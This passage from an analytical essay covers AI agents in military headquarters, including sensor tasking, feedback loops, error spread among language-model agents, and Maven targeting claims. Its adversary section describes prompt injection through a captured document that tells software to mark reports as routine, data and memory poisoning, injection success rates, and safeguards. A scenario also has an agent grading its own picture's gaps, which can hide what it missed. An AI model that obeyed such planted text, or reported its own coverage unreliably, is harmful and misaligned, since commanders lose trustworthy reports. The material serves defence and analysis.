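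But people have to choose the ceiling. If the staff considers a road in the rear safe and sets its ceiling at 0.1%, the drone will rarely go there, and the lack of sightings will seem to confirm the setting. The filter that stopped showing reports about the mined road had the same problem, except that here the reports are never produced. Assigning a few looks at random would help, as would a map that shades each area by the time since a sensor last observed it.

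### Looks that the other side notices

An enemy who sees drones over the same crossing four nights in a row may conclude that an attack will come there. Flights reveal more specific information when an agent maximises information gain, because it sends sensors where the headquarters is most uncertain, and an observer can work out what the headquarters does not know. Spreading the flights evenly over three crossings hides which one matters, but only a third of the flights then go to it. Satellites reveal less because they pass overhead anyway, and an observer who can predict the orbit usually cannot tell where the camera is pointing.

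Pointing a radar at something can alert the enemy or appear hostile. A radar has to transmit, and its signal is far stronger when it reaches an enemy receiver than when the echo returns to the radar, so the enemy can often detect the radar first. Switching from searching an area to tracking one aircraft can also look like preparation to fire. In December 2018 Japan accused a South Korean destroyer of aiming its fire-control radar at a Japanese patrol aircraft. South Korea denied it and said the ship had been searching for a fishing boat in distress.

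Flights near a border carry a similar risk, which a scheduler would not take into account if it described each look only by place, time and sensor. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American Global Hawk surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz, and the two governments disagreed about whether it had entered Iranian airspace. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike shortly before it was due.

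A request to "read" a coastline may send an aircraft towards it, so it is dangerous to give an agent that tasks sensors the permissions software developers often give programs, which can read data freely and are restricted only in what they can change. A designer can subtract a penalty from the expected value of provocative looks, but enough expected information will outweigh any finite penalty. With a penalty of 0.5, the look at B, which saved 0.61, would still go ahead. A prohibition holds however much information is expected, and Newman and DeSena treat no-fly zones this way. It is also cruder, since the same flight may be routine one month and alarming the next. For provocative looks, it seems best for the agent to propose and for a named officer who follows the political situation to decide.

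### Satellites that cue one another

Intelligence staffs use the term "tipping and cueing" when one sensor detects something and another takes a closer look. For example, a satellite that picks up radio signals might detect a ship's radar, and an imaging satellite could then photograph the ship. The tip quickly loses value. After two hours, a ship moving at 20 knots could be anywhere within 74 km of where it was detected, an area of about 17,000 square kilometres. After five minutes, the area is only 30 square kilometres, which might fit into a single image.

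The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which builds and runs American spy satellites, worked on automating this in a research programme called Sentient, and declassified documents about it in 2019. NRO's *Sentient Program* (2019) describes an automated tipping and cueing system that starts collection according to what is feasible and has a visual interface to help analysts understand its decisions. NRO's *Sentient Program White Paper* (2019) lists aims that include cataloguing normal patterns and detecting unusual behaviour. According to talking points from September 2016, also released by the NRO (2019), the programme would involve analysts "throughout the cycle" while tasking and collection ran at machine speed. The talking points also list "orchestrated collection" to fill gaps in knowledge as a core function, so the same system would identify a gap and task sensors to fill it. The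 documents are partly blacked out and give no measure of how well Sentient worked.

The NRO's need for automation has grown since then. It launched more than 200 satellites in about two and a half years, according to Breaking Defense's *NRO needs AI to manage more than 200 (and counting) satellites* (2025). Operators used to command each satellite individually. Chris Scolese, then the director, wanted users to be able to submit a question, such as how many ships are in the Taiwan Strait, and have software choose satellites from across the fleet, as well as the angles and times. Two small research satellites in the Big Impact project were testing autonomous operations in orbit.

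In April 2026 the NRO (2026) stated that its new constellation had made more than 400,000 collections in 2025 and that AI enabled its satellites to adapt their tasking. That is about 1,100 a day, few enough for a dozen people on eight-hour shifts to spend five minutes on each, so the number of images alone does not explain the need for AI. Coordination is probably harder, since satellites in low orbit move at around 17,000 miles an hour and each has only a short time over any target. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *NRO’s Proliferated Satellite Constellation Outperforming Expectations* quotes an NRO official as saying that the time between collecting and distributing data has fallen from hours to "single digit" minutes. These are the agency's own claims, and they include no comparison of the software's choices with those of human planners.

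Military users are also getting more direct control. The NRO (2025) counts direct tasking by combatant commands, the American headquarters responsible for regions such as the Pacific, among the main benefits of the larger fleet. But if several commands want the same satellite in the same ten minutes, someone still has to rank their requests, and a command in a quiet region could lose out, like the engineers with their four requests.

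Plain-language requests are meant to make tasking easier. The NRO (2026) wants tasking to become "conversational rather than complex", and Davidovic reports that in January 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, announced a $100 million prize for software that lets commanders direct autonomous vehicles in ordinary language. But someone or something still has to settle the details that a plain request leaves out. To count the ships in the Taiwan Strait, an agent has to decide whether fishing boats are ships, how old an image may be, and whether to check the same area twice. Planners today have to answer many such questions on the forms they fill in. An agent that answers them without asking the user should at least show its assumptions next to the count.

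Earlier work in the same field dealt with the ground-based radars and telescopes that track objects in orbit. Between 2010 and 2012, Newman and DeSena's laboratory built a prototype for the US Air Force that reassigned these sensors after a launch, a manoeuvre or the loss of an object. The manual process was too slow for such events, and the prototype showed that automating it was workable.

Space sensors are easier to test because most satellites follow predictable orbits, so planners can check a schedule against what the sensors then found. In Breaking Defense's *AI ‘explainability’ is a ‘major concern’ for National Reconnaissance Office* (2026), Scolese calls it "relatively easy" to verify AI that handles tasking, because people can run tests to double-check the outcome, and much harder to verify AI that fuses and analyses data. He is right about the mechanical part, because a test can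 show whether the satellite photographed the requested place at the requested time. It is harder to establish whether that was the right place to photograph, because nobody has images of the places the satellite could have photographed instead.

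## When the four tasks are linked

Most of the errors described so far start with one agent, which makes a bad match or applies a badly set threshold. When each agent works from the previous one's output, a headquarters can reach a false conclusion even though every agent works as designed. Sensor tasking turns this sequence into a loop because it shapes the next day's reports.

### One false detection

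Suppose a radar picks up a wet metal roof at a farm and reports a possible vehicle. The staff had estimated a 2% chance that an enemy unit was hiding there. Such a report is five times as likely if a unit is there as if none is, so the fusion agent correctly raises the probability to 9%. That makes the farm the most suspicious place in the sector, and the tasking agent sends drones to look at it 20 times a day instead of twice.

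Each look at the farm has a 25% chance of producing a report of a possible vehicle if a unit is there, and a 5% chance if not. The farm is empty, and 60 looks over three days produce three false reports and 57 reports of "nothing seen". At two looks a day, three false reports would have taken about a month. The filtering agent drops the 57 "nothing seen" reports as routine and now ranks the farm higher because reports of a possible vehicle are accumulating.

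Meanwhile, an allied patrol has walked through the farm and found nothing. If a unit were there, the patrol would miss it only one time in twenty. But its report has a national label, so the access agent withholds it from the analyst, who is not on the release list.

| Evidence the analyst counts | Probability of an enemy unit |
|---|---|
| Radar report | 9% |
| Radar report and three drone reports | 93% |
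| Radar report, three drone reports and the allied patrol | 39% |
| Radar report and all 60 drone looks | 0.002% |

The figures assume that errors are independent from one look to the next. Sensors would miss a unit inside a barn on most looks, so the last figure overstates the certainty, but three reports in 60 looks is exactly what we should expect from an empty farm. The analyst would probably have noticed this if the filtering agent had shown the number of looks next to the number of reports.

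### Two equally busy valleys

The same links can distort the picture for months. Suppose an eastern and a western valley have the same amount of enemy traffic, and each look at either valley has a 20% chance of detecting some. On the first day, a drone unit looks at each valley five times and gets one detection in the east and none in the west. This could easily be chance, since five looks at either valley find nothing about a third of the time. But if the tasking agent then sends all ten daily looks to the valley with more past detections, that one detection will send every later look east. After 30 days, the east will have about 59 detections and the west none, even though their traffic is the same.

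Ensign, Friedler and colleagues analysed a milder rule for police patrols in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018). In their model, an officer visits one of two districts each day, with a probability proportional to the number of incidents already recorded there, and records new incidents only in the district visited. If both districts have the same crime rate, each district's long-run share of visits is a random draw from a beta distribution that depends only on the starting counts. If each district starts with one recorded incident, every split is equally likely. If the first district starts with two and the second with one, the first has a 75% chance of ending up with more than half of the visits and a 19% chance of ending up with more than 90%.

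If the crime rates are 10% and 11%, the model eventually sends every visit to the district with 11%, but this may take an extremely long time. On average, the other district's share would fall from a half to a tenth only after the 11% district's record had grown by a factor of about 30 billion. In a campaign of a few months, early luck would matter far more than such a small difference. The effect is easier to see with larger differences. Ensign and colleagues also simulated two districts of Oakland with estimated rates of drug use, and all visits ended up in one district, although its correct share was 56.7%.

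The remedy is to correct for how often each area was observed. Suppose the eastern valley gets 270 looks and 54 detections, and the western valley 30 looks and six detections. Both valleys yield one detection for every five looks, but the raw counts make traffic look nine times as heavy in the east. Ensign and colleagues discard 90% of the incidents from a district that gets 90% of the visits, and 10% of those from the other district. Here that would leave an average of 5.4 detections for each valley. Giving detections less weight in areas that sensors visit more often has the same effect without discarding data.

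They also corrected the data going into PredPol, a commercial policing program, without changing the program itself. Its predictions were still noisy, but they then fluctuated around the correct share. A headquarters that buys closed software could do the same if it keeps a log of where its sensors looked. But the correction needs some observations, so it cannot help if nobody has looked at the western valley since the first day.

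Reports that arrive regardless of where the sensors point also weaken the loop. For the police these are calls from residents, and at the river they might come from villagers or allied patrols. Ensign and colleagues found that such reports reduce the distortion but do not remove it. Giving residents' calls half the weight would, by their formula, lower the Oakland share from 100% to about 60%, which is close to correct. The formula assumes residents report crime equally reliably everywhere, but villagers near enemy troops may be too frightened to report.

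### When a Bayesian update escapes the loop

An agent that applies Bayes' rule correctly also counts the looks that found nothing. Suppose its starting belief about each valley has the same weight as one detection in five looks. After the first day, its estimate is 20% (two in ten) for the east and 10% (one in ten) for the west. Further looks at the east keep that estimate near 20%, so the agent does not overestimate the traffic there as detections accumulate. But if it always looks at the valley with the higher estimate, its estimate for the west will stay at half the true figure.

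An error in the other direction would correct itself. If the true rate in the east were only 5%, about 20 more looks would bring its estimate below 10%, and the agent would switch to the west. The agent looks where its estimate is highest, so it gathers the data needed to correct an overestimate but not an underestimate.

*Bandit Social Learning* (2023) proves that failures of this kind occur when decision-makers always take the option that looks best, even if they hold Bayesian beliefs. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) finds that such failures remain fairly likely even after many initial samples. However, *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) recommends taking the best-looking option as a serious baseline when there are many options and little time. These studies measure success by total reward, though. An agent choosing among 500 roads might soon find a busy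 one and learn almost nothing about the rest, which is of limited use to a commander who needs to know where the enemy is.

A Bayesian agent therefore escapes the loop only if it keeps rechecking every area. It might do so because its objective rewards reducing uncertainty, or because its estimate for an unwatched area gradually rises again, as with Newman and DeSena's pseudo-tracks. It must also account for which reports the filter and the access rules held back. At the farm, Bayes' rule gave 93% when correctly applied to the four alarming reports alone.

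### Two scenarios from a naval task group

Richard and colleagues imagine an agent that maintains the common operating picture for a group of warships, using ships' radars, aircraft, submarines' acoustic sensors and allied reports. In the scenario "The system that grades its own picture", the agent decides which platforms to query by judging where the picture has gaps. The same agent therefore assesses the picture and partly determines how complete it is. If it lists ten gaps and closes all ten, its record looks perfect, even if it missed an eleventh. To find the eleventh, the staff would need to compare the agent's log of queries with a list of areas and times that people drew up separately.

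In the scenario "Nothing to declare", the agent hands the next officer at the change of watch both what the sensors observed and what it inferred from earlier observations, without distinguishing between them. Suppose a single sonar contact raises the probability of a submarine in one sector from 50% to 70%. If the next watch treats that conclusion as a new observation, the contact is counted twice and the probability rises to 84%. The higher figure may also lead to sensors being moved to that sector from others.

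Wiping the memory at each handover would prevent this, but one of the agent's main purposes is to provide continuity between watches. Richard and colleagues point out that the watches share a more consistent picture, but the new officer is less able to judge how reliable it is. The software has not changed, so current practice gives no reason to retest it.

### How errors spread between language-model agents

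Researchers have planted errors in groups of language-model agents and measured how far the errors spread. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that an agent may pass on or correct a wrong answer it receives, and may also replace a correct answer with a wrong one. The outcome depends partly on which agents read each other's messages.

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, connected six copies of GPT-3.5 in different ways and had them answer multiple-choice questions. They took 500 questions that the group had answered correctly, made one agent give a wrong answer, and measured how often the group's answer changed. The effect was greatest when every agent read every other, and up to 19% smaller in a chain. But the chain was worst at spreading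 the right answer when they gave it to one agent on questions the group had got wrong. Groups with a moderate number of links answered most accurately.

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, planted a plausible but outdated notice about a data source in the first agent's instructions. In five of the six widely used frameworks they tried for connecting agents, every agent eventually adopted the error, even in some groups with a reviewer. The error advanced one agent at a time in chains, but reached nearly all agents within three steps where they all read each other's messages. In two frameworks built around a central agent, an error that started with the central agent reached the whole group, while one that started with a subordinate reached only 9.7% in one framework and 15.9% in the other.

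They model the probability sᵢ that agent i has adopted the error. In each round, an agent drops the error with probability δ, and each agent j whose messages it reads passes the error on with probability β:

sᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − δ) sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − Π (1 − β sⱼ(t))].

The product Π runs over all the agents that i reads. A small error grows at first if βρ > δ, where ρ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of links and rises with the number of connections. For five agents that all read one another, ρ is 4. Xie and colleagues fitted β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025 for a network of this type, so βρ is 1.48, about 60 times δ. The low δ means that the agents rarely dropped the error on their own. In a one-way chain, ρ is zero, so the condition for growth is never met, but an error can still travel from one end to the other.

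The team also varied when it corrected the error. A correction at step 2 came after one round of contaminated messages, and a correction at step 6 came after 3.9 rounds. More contaminated messages have therefore built up by the time of a late correction, but these figures don't show whether the agents resist it more.

Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) report the most useful result for a headquarters in *From Local Errors to System Failures*. They gave groups of agents questions that require combining several Wikipedia articles, and planted factual errors either in the input that all agents shared or in one agent's input. They tested three language models and six ways of organising the group. Errors in the shared input lowered accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, while errors in one agent's input lowered it by only about 2 to 4. The largest model was the most accurate without errors,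 but still lost 21 to 33 points when the shared input contained them.

This seems to conflict with the tests by Xie and colleagues, in which a single planted error spread through whole groups. A likely explanation is that the other agents in Yu and colleagues' tests still had a correct copy of the input, while nothing in the material contradicted the outdated notice. The two studies also measured different things, since an agent can repeat an error that does not change the final answer.

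A central agent can also help. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) reports that, relative to a single agent, errors were amplified by a factor of 17.2 for independent agents, 7.8 for decentralised groups and 4.4 for groups with a central coordinator. This measure did not significantly predict how well the groups performed, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Still, a coordinator could plausibly catch other agents' errors while its own errors reach everyone. If so, a headquarters should check the coordinator most closely. None of these experiments let the agents direct sensors, so they did not measure the loop between tasking and fusion.

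### Safeguards and how far they have been tested

Keeping sources independent is the best-supported measure. The agents that fuse, filter and task should not all work from the same summary, and at least one source should report regardless of what the tasking agent requests. The support comes from the policing model and the experiments by Yu and colleagues, neither of which involved a military staff.

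Tracing claims to their origin also did well in tests. Xie and colleagues added a software layer that splits each message into single claims and compares them with claims it has already confirmed. It blocks contradictions and either checks uncertain claims or marks them as unverified. This kept a planted error out of the final result in at least 89% of runs. The tests covered data analysis, mathematics and general knowledge, which have correct answers to check against. A report that a unit is hiding at a farm is much harder to verify. Richard and colleagues note that simpler checks at each handover would stop a malformed message but not a well-formed false one.

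Reserved random looks follow from the theory, and they use a predictable share of the available looks. If the drone unit reserves one of its ten daily looks for the western valley, the chance of still having seen nothing there falls to about 4% after two weeks. The staff must also compare detections per look, not total detections, because nine looks a day in the east would still produce nine times as many detections.

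Richard and colleagues recommend buying from different suppliers, because systems built on the same model may fail together. This is sensible, but Shen and colleagues used copies of one model and Yu and colleagues used models from one family, so their results do not show how much mixing suppliers would help. The same false report may also mislead two different models.

Finally, a headquarters can set up a small staff cell to argue against the prevailing view. The nearest evidence comes from software agents and is discouraging. Reviewer agents did not reliably stop the error in the tests by Xie and colleagues, and debate between agents does not consistently outperform a simple vote, according to *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026). One reason may be that the reviewers read the same messages as everyone else. A human cell would therefore need access to the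 unfiltered archive, clearance for reports such as the allied patrol's, and a few sensor looks of its own. No published trial appears to have tested such a cell, or reserved random looks, in a headquarters that uses agents.

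## What an adversary can do to the agents

The wet metal roof at the farm misled the headquarters by accident, but an enemy can cause the same errors on purpose. False information can enter through the scene sensors observe, the signals they receive, the data agents store, or the text they read. The entry point determines which checks can work. For example, a digital signature can prove that a report comes from an allied patrol, but not that the launcher the patrol saw was real.

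### False scenes

An adversary can use decoys, camouflage and staged radio traffic to change what is there for sensors to observe. The sensors work properly and their reports are genuine, so the error first appears in fusion, where the agent assigns a wooden decoy launcher a track, an identity and perhaps an intent. The error then affects sensor tasking, because sensors observing the decoy could have been observing something else.

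In the summer of 2022, Ukraine built wooden copies of HIMARS, an American truck-mounted rocket launcher. In August, The Washington Post reported that Russian drones had spotted the copies and passed their positions to ships in the Black Sea, which fired at least ten cruise missiles at them within a few weeks. Ukrainian officials, who had reason to advertise a success, supplied the count. But an American diplomat told the newspaper that Russia had claimed more hits on HIMARS than the number of launchers the United States had sent, so Russia's assessment of its strikes was probably wrong as well.

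Suppose a sector contains five real launchers and 20 wooden decoys that look identical from the air. Any launcher the agent photographs has a 20% chance of being real, however many pictures it takes. If an infrared sensor detects a warm engine in 80% of the real launchers and 10% of the decoys, a warm engine raises the probability to 67%. Decoys tend to show up as disagreement between different kinds of sensor, so the best defence is to require confirmation from a second kind of sensor before the agent treats an object as identified. This requires more observations, and a determined enemy can also heat the decoys.

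Trained classifiers are also vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs constructed to make a model misclassify them. The Australian Signals Directorate warns of these in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly with the American agencies CISA and NSA and partners in Canada, New Zealand and Britain. Comparison with another kind of sensor helps here too, provided that different models interpret the data from each sensor.

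### False signals

Spoofing means sending a false signal that a receiver accepts as real. It is harder to notice than jamming because the receiver still shows a plausible position instead of losing it. Ships' transponder messages are easy to fake because the standard format includes no proof of who sent them. In June 2021, public transponder data showed a British and a Dutch warship leaving Odesa at night and approaching the Russian naval base at Sevastopol. USNI News reported that webcams showed both ships still in Odesa. A fusion agent that relied on transponders alone would have wrongly placed the two NATO warships near the Russian base.

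False satellite navigation signals also affect sensor tasking, because a drone that misjudges its own position films the wrong stretch of road and labels the images with the wrong coordinates. A large error in the drone's position would make one convoy appear as two tracks, while a smaller one would pass as ordinary measurement error and shift the convoy's track. Signs of spoofing include sudden jumps in position, impossible speeds, and disagreement with radar or with inertial navigation, which calculates a drone's position from its movements. Encrypted navigation signals are harder to imitate, but not every drone or ally can receive them.

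Agents also exchange messages, and access control depends on knowing who sent each message. An attacker who steals an agent's secret key can request documents in its name, and the requests will appear in the log as a trusted agent's usual work. The guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommends giving every agent its own cryptographic identity and verifying that identity at every exchange.

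### Poisoned data and memory

Poisoned data can do harm long after the enemy has planted it, because the agent keeps using it. An enemy might plant false examples in the data used to train a classifier, or a false note in an agent's memory. Filtering and access control seem most exposed, since both may rely on models trained on old reports and labels. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 planted documents were enough to give language models of very different sizes a hidden tendency to produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase. The experiment does not show that a subtler bias would be as easy to plant.

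Without breaking into any system, an enemy can poison a filter that learns from users' clicks. If the enemy sent harmless convoys down one road for a month, users would stop opening reports about that road, and the filter would learn to hide them. The enemy could then move bridging equipment in the next convoy.

Ordinary tests may miss poisoning, because a poisoned model can behave normally on almost every input. A false note such as "the northern radar often gives false alarms" also looks like useful experience. The main defence is to record where each training example and note came from, and to keep earlier versions of the system that the staff can restore. If the staff discover on 20 March that a false note entered the memory on 3 March, restoring the version of 2 March also deletes more than two weeks of genuine notes. With good records of where the notes came from, they can remove only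 the false note and the conclusions based on it.

### Instructions hidden in text

Suppose a patrol photographs a document in an abandoned enemy vehicle. The document contains a sentence, placed between two lists of ammunition, that instructs any software reading it to treat reports from the southern crossing as routine. An analyst would find this odd and probably report it, but an LLM agent might follow the instruction. Security researchers call this prompt injection. It can corrupt all four tasks, because the agent may hide a report, change an estimate, release a document or redirect a drone, depending on which tools it has.

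David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* why this problem is peculiar to language models. The paper compares it with SQL injection, an older attack in which people typed database commands into the fields of a web page. Developers can prevent this by passing the contents of the field to the database separately, so that it never treats them as a command. A language model receives the officer's instructions and the captured document as a single sequence of tokens and predicts the next token from all of it. Training can make the model favour the officer's instructions but cannot guarantee that it will. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and thinks it likely that nobody will ever fix the problem completely. False data can also mislead a radar tracker or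 a scheduler, but these programs do not treat measurements as instructions.

The attack can be very hard to notice. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts on 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final answer gave no sign of it. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant for urgent emails, and a marketing message makes the assistant mark an email about a critical deadline as read and leave that email out of the summary. An attack could make a filtering agent hide a report from a watch officer in the same way, and the officer would see a normal-looking list.

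Between 0.5% and 8.5% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model, and more capable models were only slightly more resistant. The participants could read the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. An enemy would usually have to discover both first, so Dziemian and colleagues regard their rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind.

### Current success rates

Some newer models resist prompt injection much better. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a benchmark on which attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Anthropic's Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. With one attempt, they succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5. Anthropic reports that in tests with a web browser and no added safeguards, 3.7% of attacks succeeded against Opus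 5, down from 31.5% for the previous version. In Anthropic's own browser software, none succeeded in 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

These figures come from a developer. Even at a 0.2% success rate, an enemy who got 1,000 such messages into the traffic could expect about two to work, if they were as effective as those in the test.

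More capable models may strengthen both attack and defence. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a Google DeepMind report, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) had 16 cooperating agents search for text that would make another model carry out an unrelated action. The most resistant model tested, Gemini 4 Argon, withstood the attack in 87% of scenarios after 150 attempts and in 66% after the full 320. Three Chinese models with published weights withstood it in only 1%. Argon was also the strongest attacker, and weaker Gemini models almost never succeeded against it within 150 attempts.

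Kurakin and colleagues switched off Google's defences outside the model and did not test Opus 5, so their results do not contradict Anthropic's. With those defences on, a version of their attack succeeded against the weaker Gemini 3.6 Flash in six of 80 scenarios from an older benchmark. They chose harmless actions for the attack, which is especially relevant to a headquarters. A model may refuse to delete files because the action looks dangerous, but marking a report as routine or moving a drone south is normal work for these agents.

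### What safeguards achieve

Developers can add safeguards around a model, such as a classifier that searches incoming text for instructions. The table compares results with and without these safeguards. Its figures come from Anthropic's page on browser agents, two VentureBeat articles on Anthropic's safety reports, and *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025), which tested layered defences on several models.

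| Test | Source | Success without safeguards | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, browser | Anthropic | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Opus 4.8, coding, one attempt | VentureBeat | 7.0% | 2.1% |
| Several models, average | *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* | 73.2% | 8.7% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, 200 attempts | VentureBeat | 78.6% | 57.1% |

In the first three tests, safeguards cut the attacks' success rate to between about an eighth and a third. Against an attacker with 200 attempts, they cut it by only about a quarter, and a headquarters should expect a persistent attacker. The tests differ too much to be used to rank the models.

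Limits enforced outside the model seem more dependable. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups against an attacker that learned from its failures. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Ordinary code that checked each answer before the user saw it let no secret through in 15,000 attacks. By the 3/n bound, the leak rate for such attacks is below 0.02%. But such a check works best on secrets that the code can recognise, such as a password. It would probably pass "Avoid the northern road after ten tonight", which gives away the informant's report.

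David C passes on a rule that an agent reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. Most companies could apply it to emails from strangers, but an intelligence section would have to apply it all day, because it reads text written by the enemy. It could split the work between two agents. One reads intercepted messages, has no tools, and can only fill in a form with a place, a time and a number of vehicles. The other can task drones but sees only the form. The form cannot include a field for free comments, because instructions could get through it, so the second agent misses any information that does not fit the other fields. The enemy can also still send a false report that fits the form, such as "six trucks at the northern crossing".

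The joint guidance is more cautious than any of these designs. CISA (2026), the American civilian cyber security agency, announced it on 1 May. It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access to sensitive data. None of the four tasks in a wartime headquarters fits that description. The guidance is for government and industry in general and does not bind military commanders. Even so, the NSA belongs to the Department of War, which unveiled Agent Network less than eight weeks later. The department may have stronger safeguards than the guidance was written for.

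### Flooding and steering

An enemy can also defeat an agent by causing so many false alerts that analysts miss the real ones, even if none of the agent's errors lasts long. Suppose an agent raises 60 alerts a day about possible rocket launchers, each for a different object, and 12 of the objects are real launchers. The analysts have time to check all 60 alerts, so they find all 12 launchers. The enemy then places 24 decoys in the open, where sensors detect each one ten times a day. The agent now raises 300 alerts a day, but the analysts can still check only 60. If the alerts look alike, the analysts find an average of 2.4 real launchers a day.

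They should still check every alert under the threshold rule if a miss is 99 times as bad as a needless interruption, because 4% of the alerts concern real launchers, but they do not have the time. A stricter threshold helps only if the decoys score lower than the launchers. An enemy who knows what the agent looks for can build decoys that score higher, and a stricter threshold then removes the alerts about real launchers first.

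Merging repeated alerts about the same object works better. It reduces the list to 84 objects, and the analysts then find 8.6 of the 12 launchers on average. On later days they can skip decoys they have already identified, although they have to recheck them occasionally in case something real has replaced one. Flooding can also affect the computers. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn of inputs designed to use up an agent's computing capacity, which would delay genuine reports even if the agent judged each one correctly.

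A sensor-tasking agent is easier for an enemy to steer if its rule is predictable. If the agent always sends drones where its estimates are most uncertain, an enemy can draw them back to an object by keeping it ambiguous, and can watch the drones to see whether this works. The staff can detect the manipulation by comparing what the agent predicted the looks would reveal with what they revealed. If a sensor is right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, ten looks at one object should split evenly between "hostile" and "not hostile" only about once in 670 cases. Such a split suggests that the object is unusual or that someone is manipulating what the sensor sees, so the agent should pass the object to a person instead of requesting an eleventh look.

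### Would a human staff do better?

Deception worked on headquarters long before they had agents, and people probably chose the wooden decoy launchers as targets. An agent that compares images, heat and radio signals for every object may well detect decoys better than a tired analyst. But it is clearly worse at resisting hidden instructions, because very few analysts would follow instructions they found in a captured document.

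People also differ in what fools them. If five analysts each have a 30% chance of falling for a trick and judge independently, all five fall for it only 0.24% of the time, whereas five copies of one model reading the same text will mostly fail together. Real analysts are less independent than this. On the *Vincennes*, several crew members reported a descent that was not happening. Still, an enemy can rehearse an attack thousands of times on a copy of a published model without anyone noticing, which is impossible with a particular watch officer. Buying models from several suppliers would only partly help, since Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked in 21 of their 41 scenarios and across several model families.

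Once somebody has found a flaw, a developer might update every copy of an agent in a day, while retraining a thousand analysts could take months. Until the flaw is found, the agent's speed helps the enemy. In three days, a filtering agent that handles 100,000 reports a day applies the same flaw to 300,000 of them, whereas an analyst who reads 400 messages a shift gets through 1,200. A successful prompt injection may leave nothing unusual in the agent's answers, which would delay its discovery.

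## How staffs, speed and authority change

Armed forces accept these risks mainly because they expect agents to do a headquarters' work with fewer people and in less time. The best-known evidence comes from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which used Maven to practise finding and striking targets in the Scarlet Dragon exercises. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people performed as well as the American cell in the 2003 Iraq war, which drew on more than 2,000 staff.

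Her team interviewed people who had built or used the system and watched one development exercise in June 2023. They were studying how the Army developed Maven, so they do not define "performance" or give an error rate. The two numbers also may not count the same thing, because the 20 people sat in the targeting cell, while the 2,000 were all the staff whose work benefited the Iraq cell. The smaller cell also had outside help, including software from at least 21 companies. Scarlet Dragon ended with live rounds fired at practice targets, so a wrong identification would not have killed anyone.

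The comparison has since become a standard claim. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said the 20 could "match and even exceed" the older cell, according to Breaking Defense. Palantir executives repeated the comparison on an earnings call, as reported in The Stack's *Palantir boasts of military AI target detection wins as growth surges*. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls it the most striking public measure of the system's productivity and quotes Probasco for it. These look like repetitions of one assessment rather than independent confirmation.

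### From a hope to a capability

A second figure, 1,000 an hour, changed meaning as it spread. In Probasco's brief, Army leaders hoped units would make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, with each decision choosing or dismissing a target. Whitworth still called this a vision in May 2025, according to MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* (2025). Ten months later, Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (2026) reported at second hand that he had said Maven could generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour.

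Software can generate a recommendation without anyone deciding whether it is right. If a cell of 20 people had to decide on 1,000 recommended targets in an hour, each person would have 72 seconds per target.

The public figures on accuracy are old. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on Maven, reports that more than half of the system's detections were wrong in its first deployment, in Somalia. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting from 2024, says that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Today's models are probably better, but the claims about speed don't include a newer accuracy figure. At 60% accuracy, 1,000 recommendations an hour would include 400 misidentified objects.

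### Thirteen thousand targets in Iran

The largest claim concerns the war with Iran. In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026) told a House subcommittee on 14 May that Maven and a related data platform had enabled US forces to strike "upwards of 13,000 targets" in weeks. Stanley is responsible for both systems as the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. He wrote that they had compressed targeting timelines "from days into seconds", and that the time needed to synchronise targeting across the region had fallen from weeks to hours. Presumably the first claim refers to single targets and the second to coordinating many strikes, but he defines neither and does not explain how the times were measured. His statement gives no figures for wrong targets or civilian deaths, and does not estimate how many strikes would have happened without the software.

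Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI* (2026) puts the campaign at 38 days, which works out to about 340 targets a day. The Pentagon disclosed that peak daily use of Maven's language models had risen by 4,425%, but declined to give examples of what they had produced. CSIS calls the first day's total of more than 1,000 targets a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. But Manson said in Tech Policy Press' *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* that AI does not necessarily explain that total, which would also depend on how many aircraft and missiles were available and which targets staff had prepared before the war.

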